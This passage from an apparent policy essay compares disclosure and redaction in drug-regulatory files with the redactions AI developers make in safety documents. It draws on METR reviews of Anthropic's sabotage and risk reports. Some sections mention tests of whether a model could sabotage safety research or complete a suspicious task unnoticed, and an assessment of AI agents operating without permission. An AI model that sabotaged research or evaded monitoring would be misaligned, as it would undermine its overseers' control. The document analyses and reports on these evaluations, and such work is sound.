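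The one-in-10,000 figure is the best-known evidence that regulatory files contain few secrets, but the share of pages removed is a poor measure of how much the removed information was worth. The average document was about 400 pages long, while a formula or a plan for the next drug may fit on one page. Also, about a quarter of the files were for generic medicines or close variants of existing ones, whose makers presumably had less to hide.

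Companies can also keep a secret from being published by leaving it out of the report. In Pink Sheet's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy*, Stephen Bamford of the drug company Janssen recommended this as the safest approach. If companies follow this advice, a low redaction rate is partly a result of secrets being left out of the reports.

Still, companies asked for no commercial redactions in 26 of the 54 files. Some may have expected the agency to refuse, but a company that feared serious losses would probably have asked anyway. The proposals that the agency rejected appeared in only 145 documents, or 4% of the total.

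Rivals read the files. When the agency surveyed users of its website in 2017, 62% of the 131 respondents worked in or for the pharmaceutical industry. They said they used the data to check how others had complied with the policy, compare their own work with other companies' work, and track competitors. One respondent from a small company gave the reason as "Competitor review, state of the art information gathering". The survey was voluntary, so the true share of industry readers could differ, but the agency had e-mailed it to academic and medical organisations, which should have raised the share of respondents from outside the industry.

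### Why publication stopped in 2018 and resumed in 2023

The agency paused publication because Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and it had to cut back less urgent work to manage the move. It published its last trial reports before the pause on 4 December 2018, according to *Reporting of harms in oncological clinical study reports*. An agency official told The Transmitter that publication would remain suspended "until we are more settled in Amsterdam" (*Canada makes clinical trial data available to public*). Neither the official nor the agency's own report gave harm to drug companies as a reason.

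The agency made an exception for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. *Transparency* (Quigley, 2023), a set of slides for an industry meeting, reported that companies proposed commercial redactions in only 7 of the 46 files published in 2022, and that the agency accepted some of these in 3. The share of redacted pages was again 0.01%. Vaccine makers were competing hard at the time, so this is better evidence than the first year's results, which included many generics. But by then companies had a good idea of which requests the agency would refuse.

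In December 2022 the agency's management board decided to restart the policy for other medicines. The agency did so in September 2023, but only for medicines with a new active substance, and published the first packages in January 2024. It had planned to expand the programme from April 2025. It now aims to publish within 120 days of its expert committee's opinion. Companies can propose redactions until 30 days after the opinion, and the review can take up to 84 days. Mondaq's *Relaunch of the EMA's policy on the proactive publication of clinical data* adds that the agency won't accept the removal of entire paragraphs or pages.

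The suspension shows that when a regulator has to check every redaction, publication can stop for years if its staff are needed elsewhere. California's SB 53 avoids this problem, but only by leaving redactions unchecked.

### Canada's programme and the American pilot

In 2019, Canada changed its law so that clinical information in a drug company's file stops being confidential once Health Canada, the national regulator, makes its final decision on the drug (Canada Gazette, *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations (Public Release of Clinical Information)*, 2019). The rule also covers higher-risk medical devices and, on request, files that companies submitted before 2019.

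A company can keep two kinds of clinical information confidential. It can withhold trial data that it didn't use to support the application, because such data might reveal what it plans to use the drug for next. It can also withhold descriptions of tests or methods that only it uses, but it must still release the results. As in Europe, companies propose redactions and the regulator makes the final decision.

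Industry wanted both exceptions to cover more, including any manufacturing details or advice from foreign regulators that appeared in clinical documents. Some researchers wanted the exceptions removed, because withholding a method can prevent outsiders from reanalysing the data. Health Canada kept both and pointed out that comparable redactions in Europe had affected 0.01% of the published information. It also said companies could propose redacting manufacturing details wherever they appeared, because the rule had never required their publication.

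Health Canada expected the rule to cost industry nothing. It didn't count the cost of preparing redactions because companies don't have to propose them. Like California's estimates for SB 53, this estimate leaves out proprietary cost. A company that saved money by proposing no redactions might lose more to its competitors.

Canada has published files much faster than Europe. *Optimizing the Data Available Via Health Canada's Clinical Information Portal* reports that the regulator had released data from more than 160 submissions by the third year of its programme.

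| | Medicines and devices published on the regulator's own initiative, to April 2021 | Median time from decision to publication |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | 123 | 511 days |
| Health Canada | 73 | 150 days |
| US Food and Drug Administration | 1 | 33 days |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began a pilot in January 2018 to publish trial reports for nine recently approved drugs. It published the reports for one of them and announced in March 2020 that it was ending the pilot. Anyone who wants other trial reports from the FDA has to request them under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the agency withhold confidential commercial information.

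An FDA spokesperson told The Transmitter that American trade secret law gives the agency less freedom to publish than its Canadian and European counterparts have. Amy Kapczynski, a law professor at Yale, thought the FDA had more freedom than it admitted, because courts largely defer to agencies on what counts as confidential. Companies were sending much the same kind of trial evidence to all three regulators. American competitors could read a company's report once it appeared on the Canadian website, which reduced the protection the company got from the FDA's secrecy.

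### What European courts accept as proof of harm

Anyone in the EU can also request documents from the agency under a 2001 public access law. In July 2015 a pharmaceutical company requested the main trial report on Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy made by PTC Therapeutics. According to the General Court (2018), the EU's lower court, PTC insisted that the entire report was confidential and refused to propose redactions.

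The agency decided to release the report with its own redactions, which covered batch numbers, details of materials and equipment, exploratory laboratory tests, the method for measuring how much of the drug was in the body, and discussions with the FDA about the trial's design. PTC sued, and in July 2016 the court's president suspended the release while the case continued. MSD Animal Health brought a similar case over toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. In that case, too, a competitor had asked for the documents.

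PTC argued that competitors could benefit from its expensive research without paying for it. Both companies wanted the courts to presume that reports like theirs were confidential. An Advocate General, who advises the EU's highest court, agreed with them, according to Plesner's *EU Domstolen afviser generel formodning for fortrolighed for kliniske og toksikologiske forsoeg* (2020), but the court did not. It held that an agency may presume that a category of documents is confidential but can choose to examine each document instead.

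The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) explains that a company opposing disclosure must identify the passages whose release would harm it and describe the data's nature, purpose and scope. It must also show how release would "specifically and actually" undermine its commercial interests, and that this harm is reasonably foreseeable. A general claim that someone might misuse the data isn't enough. The company has to make its case before the agency decides, so the courts disregarded witness statements that the drug company PTC produced afterwards.

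Both companies lost because they hadn't met this standard. The court didn't find that publication was harmless, and a company that had identified a particular method and explained how a competitor would use it might have won. These companies had strong reasons to describe the harm in detail and lawyers to help them, so their failure to do so may mean that there was little to describe. However, PTC had also chosen to defend the whole report, which left it without a fallback. A company that explains exactly how a passage could hurt it also has to trust the agency with that explanation.

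EU legislation has since also favoured disclosure. The Clinical Trials Regulation, which took effect in 2022, treats the data in a trial report as generally not confidential once regulators have authorised the medicine, as Bristows' *The Court of Justice confirms the EMA's approach to transparency* explains.

The 2001 access law also covers the European Commission, so a competitor could similarly ask the Commission's AI Office for a full model report that the developer had published only as a summary. The AI Office could probably refuse more easily than the medicines agency could, because the court left institutions free to presume confidentiality and the AI Act contains confidentiality rules.

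### How drug companies respond to rivals' results

Since 2007, American law has required companies to post the results of many clinical trials on a public website within a year of completing them. But the government imposed no penalties in the law's first seven years, according to Capkun and Wang in *Why Pharma Firms Withhold Trial Results Despite Regulation*. They cite an estimate that as many as 83% of trials missed the deadline, so companies in effect had a choice. In *Do firms respond to peer disclosures?*, Capkun, Lou and colleagues (2023) studied whether companies' decisions to post results depended on what their rivals had posted.

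The study used 4,794 observations from 2008 to 2014. A company was less likely to disclose its results if rivals had already disclosed the results of many closely related trials. The link was stronger where more trials were competing. It was weaker where the company was further along in its research than its rivals, and where rivals' results were bad news for the company's share price.

Capkun and Wang suggest that investors learn about a field from rivals' results. Once investors understand the field well, a company gains less by publishing its own results, but competitors can still use what it reveals. This is the trade-off in Verrecchia's model of costly disclosure, except that rivals' publications reduce the benefit. It implies that disclosure by some companies won't necessarily lead others to follow. If a few AI developers publish detailed system cards, customers and investors may learn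 enough about the technology for the others to feel less pressure to publish theirs, and an unenforced law wouldn't change that.

Companies were also more likely to abandon an ongoing trial when more rivals had disclosed related results. They may have seen that the market was too crowded or that the approach didn't work. If the approach didn't work, abandoning the trial would clearly benefit society, because patients and money could go to better trials. The company that disclosed the failure may lose nothing, except perhaps the advantage of a rival wasting money on the same approach.

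Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, also found that drug companies in more competitive markets were less likely to disclose trial results, and concluded that they prioritized secrecy in those markets. This fits the evidence from redacted contracts. Theory does not settle whether competition increases or reduces disclosure, but more competition goes with less disclosure in this industry, where the information is technical and expensive to produce.

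In 2017 the US government tightened its rules on posting clinical trial results. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, found that companies then disclosed more results, and sooner, but took longer to complete their trials. A company that expects to see a rival's results soon may slow its own research to wait for them. This delay can occur even if no published result hurts the company that published it. An AI developer seems unlikely to delay a new model to read a competitor's system card, but it might put off developing an expensive new safety test if it expects another developer to publish one.

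### When the government has promised secrecy

In the United States, a government that publishes a company's trade secrets may have to pay for them. The Constitution's Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation, and courts treat trade secrets as property. Hattingh (2025) explains in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* how two cases apply this principle to information that companies gave to regulators.

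The chemical company Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides, and a later law let the agency publish such data to protect health or the environment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that publishing data Monsanto had submitted under an official assurance of secrecy would be a taking of property, because the company had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that those data would stay secret. Monsanto had no such expectation for data it submitted after the new law, because it knew the agency might publish them and chose to submit them anyway to get its products approved.

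The justices left the law in place and told Monsanto to seek compensation from the federal government, so Hattingh overstates the ruling in writing that the court "struck down" part of the law. In practice, the government could break its promise and publish if it paid compensation, and Monsanto would have had to show what its secrets were worth.

The earlier promise mattered because a company that submits data under a guarantee of secrecy gives up nothing by doing so, and may have paid for research because it trusted the guarantee. If the government then publishes the data, it destroys an asset it had led the company to count on. Without the guarantee, the company could have weighed the risk of publication before submitting.

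The second case extended this protection to companies that had received no promise. Massachusetts had passed a law allowing it to publish the ingredients of tobacco products where this could reduce risks to public health. In 2002 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked the law after a challenge by Philip Morris and other tobacco companies. According to Hattingh, the court held that the companies could reasonably expect to keep their ingredients secret because American law had traditionally let them do so.

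Hattingh worries that the new AI laws will create the same expectation. SB 53's redaction rule has no exception for the public interest. After several years under that rule, a developer could argue that it had invested in the belief that its secrets were safe, and challenge a stricter law on that basis. Hattingh therefore wants the laws to limit secrecy now and to let states contest redactions.

The argument is strongest for what developers send to the government in confidence. California's public-records exemption for summaries of internal-use risk comes close to the guarantee of confidentiality in Monsanto. If the state later published summaries it already had, a developer could bring a similar claim over any trade secrets in them. Publishing only future summaries would be safer, since developers would write them knowing the rules. Confidential reporting can therefore make it more expensive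 to publish the same documents later, a disadvantage missing from the economic models that support confidential reporting.

AI developers would also be in a stronger position than Monsanto in one respect. Monsanto got permission to sell its pesticides in return for its data, and the court treated this as a voluntary exchange. SB 53 requires documents from developers without giving them a licence or a comparable benefit. Hattingh notes that states could offer something in return, such as protection from some lawsuits, and that even a law that takes property can survive if the state lets owners claim compensation.

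### Does the comparison hold for AI developers?

The comparison between medicines and frontier AI holds well in one respect, in that the documents the law makes public mostly leave out the most valuable secrets of drug companies and AI developers. Europe publishes a medicine's test results without the manufacturing details, and a system card reports how a model performed without explaining how to train it.

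But drug companies keep legal protections after publication. A patent stops competitors from selling the same drug, even if they have read every trial report. Companies also get a period of data exclusivity, normally eight years in the EU, during which a maker of generic copies can't use the original company's trials to get its own version approved. The medicines agency relied on this when it rejected PTC's objections. In Canada, some researchers and health professionals argued that data exclusivity, together with terms forbidding commercial use of the published data, made the exceptions for confidential information unnecessary.

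AI developers have no equivalent of data exclusivity, because releasing a model in the United States doesn't require a regulator's approval that could be denied to a competitor. A developer that reads about a useful test or safeguard in a rival's system card can adopt it the same day, unless the rival has patented it. Data exclusivity also restricts only competitors who need the same regulator's permission, so even drug companies aren't protected from rivals that sell in countries with weaker rules. Publishing files on medicines has done little harm partly because of these protections, and AI developers can't count on the same outcome without them.

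Laboratory methods and future plans accounted for 42 of the 109 redactions that the medicines agency accepted, but they took up a tiny part of the reports, which consist largely of trial results. A frontier AI framework consists mostly of methods and plans. A regulator that applied the agency's standard to a framework might therefore accept redactions on far more than one page in 10,000, although much of a typical framework is too general to qualify as secret.

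Under a rule like Canada's second exception, an AI developer could withhold the details of a test that only it uses and still publish the results. This would protect the part that a rival could copy, but it would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the test was sound. Canadian researchers made the same complaint about drug trials. The problem could be worse for AI, because drug trials follow established standards and tests for dangerous capabilities mostly don't.

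Drug files also stay relevant for much longer. Doctors may prescribe a medicine for decades, so a trial report published 511 days late is still useful to them and their patients. A developer may have replaced an AI model by then, so any delay would have to be much shorter, though it might still give the developer some protection. Capkun and Wang found that companies which met the one-year deadline for trial results often published just before it, and suggest that disclosure may harm a company less once it has used its head start. This is weak evidence, because companies also leave paperwork until the last minute for ordinary reasons. Canada's median delay of 150 days would cover a large part of a leading model's time on the market, and is probably too long for a safety document meant to inform people about a model they are already using.

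The regulator's power over the company may matter just as much. A drug company that leaves too much out of its trial reports risks losing its approval, which limits how far it can follow Bamford's advice. An AI developer doesn't need approval under SB 53, so it can protect itself by writing less. Its documents, like the medicines files, might then show few redactions and do it little competitive harm, but the reason would be that it had left more out.

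## What AI developers black out, and what reviewers of the full text found

The European Medicines Agency compares redacted drug trial documents with the full versions, but no official does this for AI developers' documents. However, Anthropic has let an independent evaluator read several of its risk reports in full and publish an opinion on Anthropic's redactions. These reviews are the most direct evidence of whether safety documents contain anything a rival could use.

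### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic's pilot Sabotage Risk Report assessed the chance that Claude Opus 4 and similar models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research. Anthropic (2025) said it removed some passages from the public version because they would have made misuse easier, and others because they would have revealed commercially sensitive information.

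Anthropic asked for public comment on these decisions. The reviewers behind METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applied four tests:

- What is the nature and scope of the redactions?
- Do the reasons that Anthropic gave for them hold up?
- Do they strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's interest in transparency?
- Does any missing passage matter to the reviewers' own disagreements with the report?

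The redactions were fairly small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR agreed that every redaction fitted the two stated reasons and that the details "would plausibly benefit" Anthropic's competitors. It thought the public would have gained little from seeing any of the redacted text. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that nothing else was missing.

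A safety document can contain information that rivals could use. But the sensitive passages were mostly about how Anthropic builds its models, and the company could remove them without losing most of its argument about risk.

Two of the missing items did matter. Anthropic's argument relied partly on Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The first item, part of the evidence for this, was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The second item was details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this evidence for the public. Anthropic responded by telling readers what kind of evidence it had shared with METR, but kept the evidence itself secret, which METR considered appropriate.

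The reviewers' agreement that the risk was also low for Opus 4.1 depended on this secret information, so the public has to take it on trust. The estimate of effective compute would also interest a rival, because it indicates how much Anthropic had scaled up its training. In this report, only a few figures mattered to both the public and competitors.

### Five redactions and many private answers

Anthropic's next Sabotage Risk Report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five redacted passages, each with a footnote giving the reason. Four footnotes cited intellectual property and one cited public safety. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the version METR received in March, publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. Anthropic could have released part of one passage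 with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on the reviewers' conclusions.

The reviewers quibbled with two of the labels. One passage that Anthropic had labelled as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. The passage labelled as public safety also protected the company's own operational security. The first distinction could matter under SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets but has no separate exemption for commercially sensitive information, which isn't always a trade secret. Only someone who had read the passage could have noticed the mislabelling.

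Anthropic also privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some of the answers changed METR's assessment. The reviewers first saw a significant gap in the evidence on whether Anthropic's training rewarded models for seeking power, but downgraded it to a minor one after seeing more results. They also learned that an automated check had failed to run on 4% of the training environments. Anthropic told them that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the published score was probably too high. This slightly reduced their worry about that ability, but made them expect more undetected errors in the report's other experiments.

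Anthropic had never written any of this into the report, so the public version showed no redactions for it. A count of redactions therefore understates what a developer withholds, just as it does for drug companies that keep secrets out of their trial reports. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included the information. It is hard to see what a rival would gain from knowing that a check had failed on 4% of environments, so fear of competitors doesn't explain every omission.

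A clearer example is the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger that AI could automate AI research and make progress too fast to control. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found no marked redactions there to assess, but the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of 16 employees.

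Anthropic reported that none of the employees believed Opus 4.6 met its threshold, roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The reviewers saw the questions and found that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Five employees had at first given higher answers, as Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, and Anthropic had followed up with each of them. One never answered the question directly, so the reviewers considered "none" inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

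In its summary of the review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that the published evidence didn't establish this. METR based its own conclusion on its tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. The wording of a staff survey would have been almost useless to a rival, and publishing it would have let outsiders find these flaws themselves. The risk of helping competitors is therefore a poor explanation for leaving the wording out, though Anthropic may have thought it too detailed to include.

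### An appendix and an incident removed in full

The contents list in the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the title of one appendix only as "Appendix redacted". It comes between an appendix on the protections for different models and one on preventing the theft of model weights, so it may concern security, but readers can't tell its subject or length. Anthropic wrote that the report might meet some legal requirements and that it would use separate documents for the rest. SB 53's limits on redaction don't apply to material the law doesn't require, so Anthropic can decide for itself what to remove from it.

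In April, Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and again said it had removed some text because it could increase misuse or was commercially sensitive.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a Claude model's review of a section of the draft. Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the section misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). After 24 minutes, the model called the section candid and largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about how well its models were aligned with the company's intentions. It argued that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and that Anthropic could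 have published a more abstract account.

Anthropic published this objection with two others and called them fair. It said the other two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it kept the incident secret. Claude is hardly an independent reviewer, as it pointed out, but Anthropic had little reason to publish a complaint about its own secrecy if it thought the complaint was baseless. The complaint doesn't show why Anthropic redacted the incident, since the account could contain a valuable training method, a security weakness or something embarrassing.

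In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator thezvi (2026) praised Anthropic for volunteering so much new information, some of it alarming, across 186 pages. But thezvi worried that the missing incident might be worse than the published ones, which Anthropic had described only as a representative sample.

The failures Anthropic published were bad enough to suggest that it didn't redact mainly to avoid embarrassment. It disclosed that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons hadn't covered 133 million exchanges involving contractors, and it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. It also admitted that it had repeatedly trained models on material it had meant to exclude. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed such failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps.

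### Evidence about the speed of research

The largest redactions came in November 2026, after Anthropic gave outside reviewers extensive access to judge how much AI was accelerating its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they protected.

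METR's accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But the reviewers thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, the point at which automation doubles the pace of AI progress.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the review, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. The reviewers calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two"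 would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false. But it left out uncertainty that was very important to anyone judging whether the company had reached its own threshold. That uncertainty reveals no method, and a rival that had read "not yet by a factor of 2" would have learned only a little more from it. Anthropic had another possible reason to prefer the firmer wording, since it had said it planned to complete several safeguards by the time its models reached the threshold.

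The evidence behind the estimate could be much more useful to competitors than the estimate itself. Charnock and colleagues gave a similar warning about details of internal use. If a developer has found which research tasks AI can take over and how to organise the work, a rival could copy the arrangement without repeating the trial and error.

About two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had assessed a different part of the same August report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but it removed nothing. Part of the reason may be that these reviewers had read only the internal risk report, while the November reviewers saw much more. The subject probably mattered too, since evidence about whether a model will misbehave is less useful to a competitor trying to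 build a better model than evidence about what makes research faster.

| Document | What Anthropic removed | How much it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Small passages on four subjects | Two items were material to the reviewers' assessment |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Five passages | Little influence on the reviewers' conclusions |
| Risk report, August 2026 | One incident in full, among other text | Claude considered it highly informative about alignment |
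| Outside assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative | The reviewers could publish their main conclusions but not most of the basis for them |

The first three documents in the table are Anthropic's own, while the fourth is an outsider's account of internal evidence that Anthropic might never have discussed in public otherwise. Giving a reviewer more access can lead to more redactions, and the public may still learn more than it would have without the review. The table therefore does not by itself show growing secrecy.

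### Redactions by OpenAI, Google and Meta

Anthropic also took part in a joint exercise with Google, Meta and OpenAI for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company provided access to its most capable internal models and nonpublic information about how it used and monitored AI. It could redact or anonymise any nonpublic information about itself. Until it approved such information for publication, it could also leave the project without anyone announcing its departure.

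METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. But it mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Readers therefore can't count the redactions or compare how much each company removed.

SB 53 is stricter because it requires a developer to describe and justify each redaction in the documents it must publish. But this requirement covers only text that the developer wrote and then removed. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI could publish a framework with no redactions and still tell an evaluator far more in private. The absence of redactions is therefore weak evidence that a developer has no commercially sensitive information about its risks.

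The exercise also gives a reason to be cautious about the favourable verdicts on Anthropic's redactions. METR admits that its need for good working relationships with developers affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The European Medicines Agency rejected most of the redactions drug companies proposed, while the reviewers of Anthropic's first two sabotage reports found nearly all of its redactions reasonable. Anthropic may have chosen its redactions more carefully, but the agency could also refuse redactions, and companies couldn't respond by denying it access to their next file.

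The terms have since become somewhat better for reviewers. Anthropic could veto the review of its February risk report. For the November assessment, Anthropic could still redact nonpublic information, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and to say whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

### Similar facts that developers publish by choice

Developers sometimes publish information that looks similar to what they redact. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than its best Mythos model and that it didn't plan to release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also published the model's score on an internal test of what share of past technical problems at Anthropic a model can trace to their causes. Model 2 scored 62.8%, according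 to thezvi, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thought a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff.

In the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic redacted details of how its models differed across generations. The August scores also show a difference between models, but a rival can learn from them only that Model 2 is better at this work and by how much, not how Anthropic achieved the improvement.

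OpenAI published its own figures on research automation in November 2026, the same month that Anthropic's redactions on the subject became public. It estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks without help, up from 23% in March, counting only tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It also said that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. In early December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He was responding to OpenAI's suggestion that developers use perplexity to agree on capability limits.

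These releases show that the companies consider some facts about their research safe enough to share. They may benefit from sharing them, because impressive results attract investors and staff, and figures like Kaplan's can influence policy. But each company chooses which figures to release. OpenAI's averages across many tasks could be harmless to publish even if the records behind them would be valuable to a competitor, so its openness doesn't prove that Anthropic redacted too much.

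### Whether any rival has gained

The reviewers of the 2025 pilot report considered it plausible that competitors would benefit from the redacted details, but they couldn't observe this, because competitors hadn't seen those details. The only possible evidence of such a benefit comes from what developers did publish.

The best-known case is Ding's example, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 with a warning about its ability to find software flaws. Anthropic delayed the model's wider release and used it in Project Glasswing, an effort to find flaws in widely used software. The Next Web reported that the project found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. OpenAI then expanded its existing cybersecurity programme.

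OpenAI may not have been reacting to Anthropic's news, although the order of events suggests it was. It already had the programme and may have planned to expand it anyway. All of Anthropic's rivals heard the news at the same time, so researchers can't compare those that heard it with those that didn't, as they could with Pennsylvania's drillers. Even if OpenAI was reacting, it may have been reacting to the danger, in which case more work on defence would be a benefit of the warning, not a sign that OpenAI had learned something commercially useful.

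Even proof that OpenAI had reacted to Mythos Preview wouldn't show that Anthropic's safety documents caused the reaction. Competitors learned from the announcement that the model existed and what it could do, and news of an impressive product can spur rivals whether or not it comes with a warning. Anthropic had removed commercially sensitive text from the risk report, but that couldn't hide the fact that the model existed.

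Anthropic's August report discussed how the company's work speeds up AI development elsewhere. According to thezvi's summary, other companies train models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, use Claude in their own development, pick up Anthropic's research, and invest more once they see what is possible and profitable. Thezvi adds that developers push harder when they fall behind, and considers the effect on OpenAI obvious. Most of this would continue if Anthropic stopped publishing safety documents, so any additional effect of those documents is hard to isolate.

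Stronger evidence would be an internal record showing that a rival changed its plans because of a particular passage, or a distinctive method that a rival adopted soon after a safety document described it. Without such evidence, the case for proprietary cost in frontier AI rests mainly on what developers hide and on reviewers' judgment that the hidden details would be useful.

### The xAI lawsuit

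In December 2025 the AI developer xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no provision for redacting trade secrets. xAI argued that information about its datasets was a trade secret that competitors could exploit, and that forcing it to publish that information would take its property without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

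xAI sued just before the law took effect, so it could only predict losses and not document them. The case is also an imperfect guide to SB 53. The choice of training data directly affects how good a model is, while a framework can describe thresholds and responsibilities without mentioning it. A developer that can redact its trade secrets would also find it harder to argue that the law had taken them.

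### Hattingh's case for limits on redaction

In a September 2025 Lawfare article, the legal scholar Hattingh argued that state AI laws should restrict the use of trade secrecy to justify redactions. The bills then before legislators in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois all allowed such redactions. Trade secrets can include research ideas, knowledge of what doesn't work, and sometimes even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability. Companies in other fields have claimed trade secrecy for the diversity of their workforce and for algorithms that courts used in sentencing.

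Hattingh sees two immediate dangers in such a broad right. A valid redaction may remove what the public needs to understand a risk. For example, if a developer invented an efficient safety test that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise, it could legally redact the entire procedure. A developer may also have a less respectable reason to hide something, and redact it even though it only arguably counts as a trade secret. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only when someone challenges the claim, and the bills gave nobody a clear way to do that.

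Companies withheld a good deal about fracking chemicals and company contracts where officials did little checking, which supports the second concern. The reviews of Anthropic found little of this, apart from one inaccurate label. But Anthropic invited the reviewers, and a developer abusing redactions would be less likely to do so. The November assessment is closer to Hattingh's first danger, since the evidence may well have been a genuine secret but was also what readers most needed.

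To address that danger, Hattingh proposes a public-interest exception. A developer couldn't rely on trade secrecy to withhold information necessary to "reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how it manages them. It could still redact that information to protect public safety or national security, and could withhold less important trade secrets. The exception has precedents in other fields. California law excludes some health and safety data from trade secret protection, and Pennsylvania's storage tank rules can require even a trade secret to be disclosed for public safety.

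The second proposal is a procedure for challenging redactions. The developer would send the attorney general its redactions and the reasons for them. If the attorney general objected, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public, and would then publish the revised document. Legislators could make these reviews optional or mandatory, or give them to an independent body. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already require companies to defend withholding information if challenged, and let members of the public petition for a challenge.

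Hattingh argues that this wouldn't burden developers unduly, partly because they would remain free to decide what to put in a framework and how to phrase it. But this freedom also makes the exception easy to avoid, because a developer that expects to lose an argument over redacting a passage can leave it out of the framework, and the state would have no redaction to contest.

The exception might also do the most harm where it applies, since it would cover the secrets that matter most to the public. Anthropic said that the evidence it redacted in November could accelerate other developers. If that is true, publishing it could increase the danger being assessed. Anthropic could make the same argument under Hattingh's rule by calling this a risk to public safety, so the rule would not end the dispute.

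Reviewing redactions also takes expertise and staff. Europe's medicines agency slowed and then halted publication because it lacked staff. An attorney general's office would have to judge what a competing laboratory could do with an unfamiliar training method before a newer model replaced the one in question. Holding many developers' full documents would also make the office a target for theft.

A less demanding rule could require every large developer to accept the kind of review Anthropic agreed to with METR, in which a specialist reads the full evidence and tells the public whether the conclusions depend on anything missing from the public version. Developers wouldn't have to publish any secrets. However, Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by developers would have the interest or expertise to judge disputed trade secrets, so the value of the review would depend heavily on who appoints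 the specialist.

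## Late, missing and vaguer AI safety documents

A developer can keep information from its rivals without redacting it, by publishing the system card weeks after the model, leaving a subject out, or describing a safeguard too generally for anyone to copy. But developers may also publish late or vaguely because they are short of staff, because the results are embarrassing, or because they fear that regulators will enforce what they wrote. These motives often fit the evidence better than fear of what competitors might learn.

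### When system cards appeared

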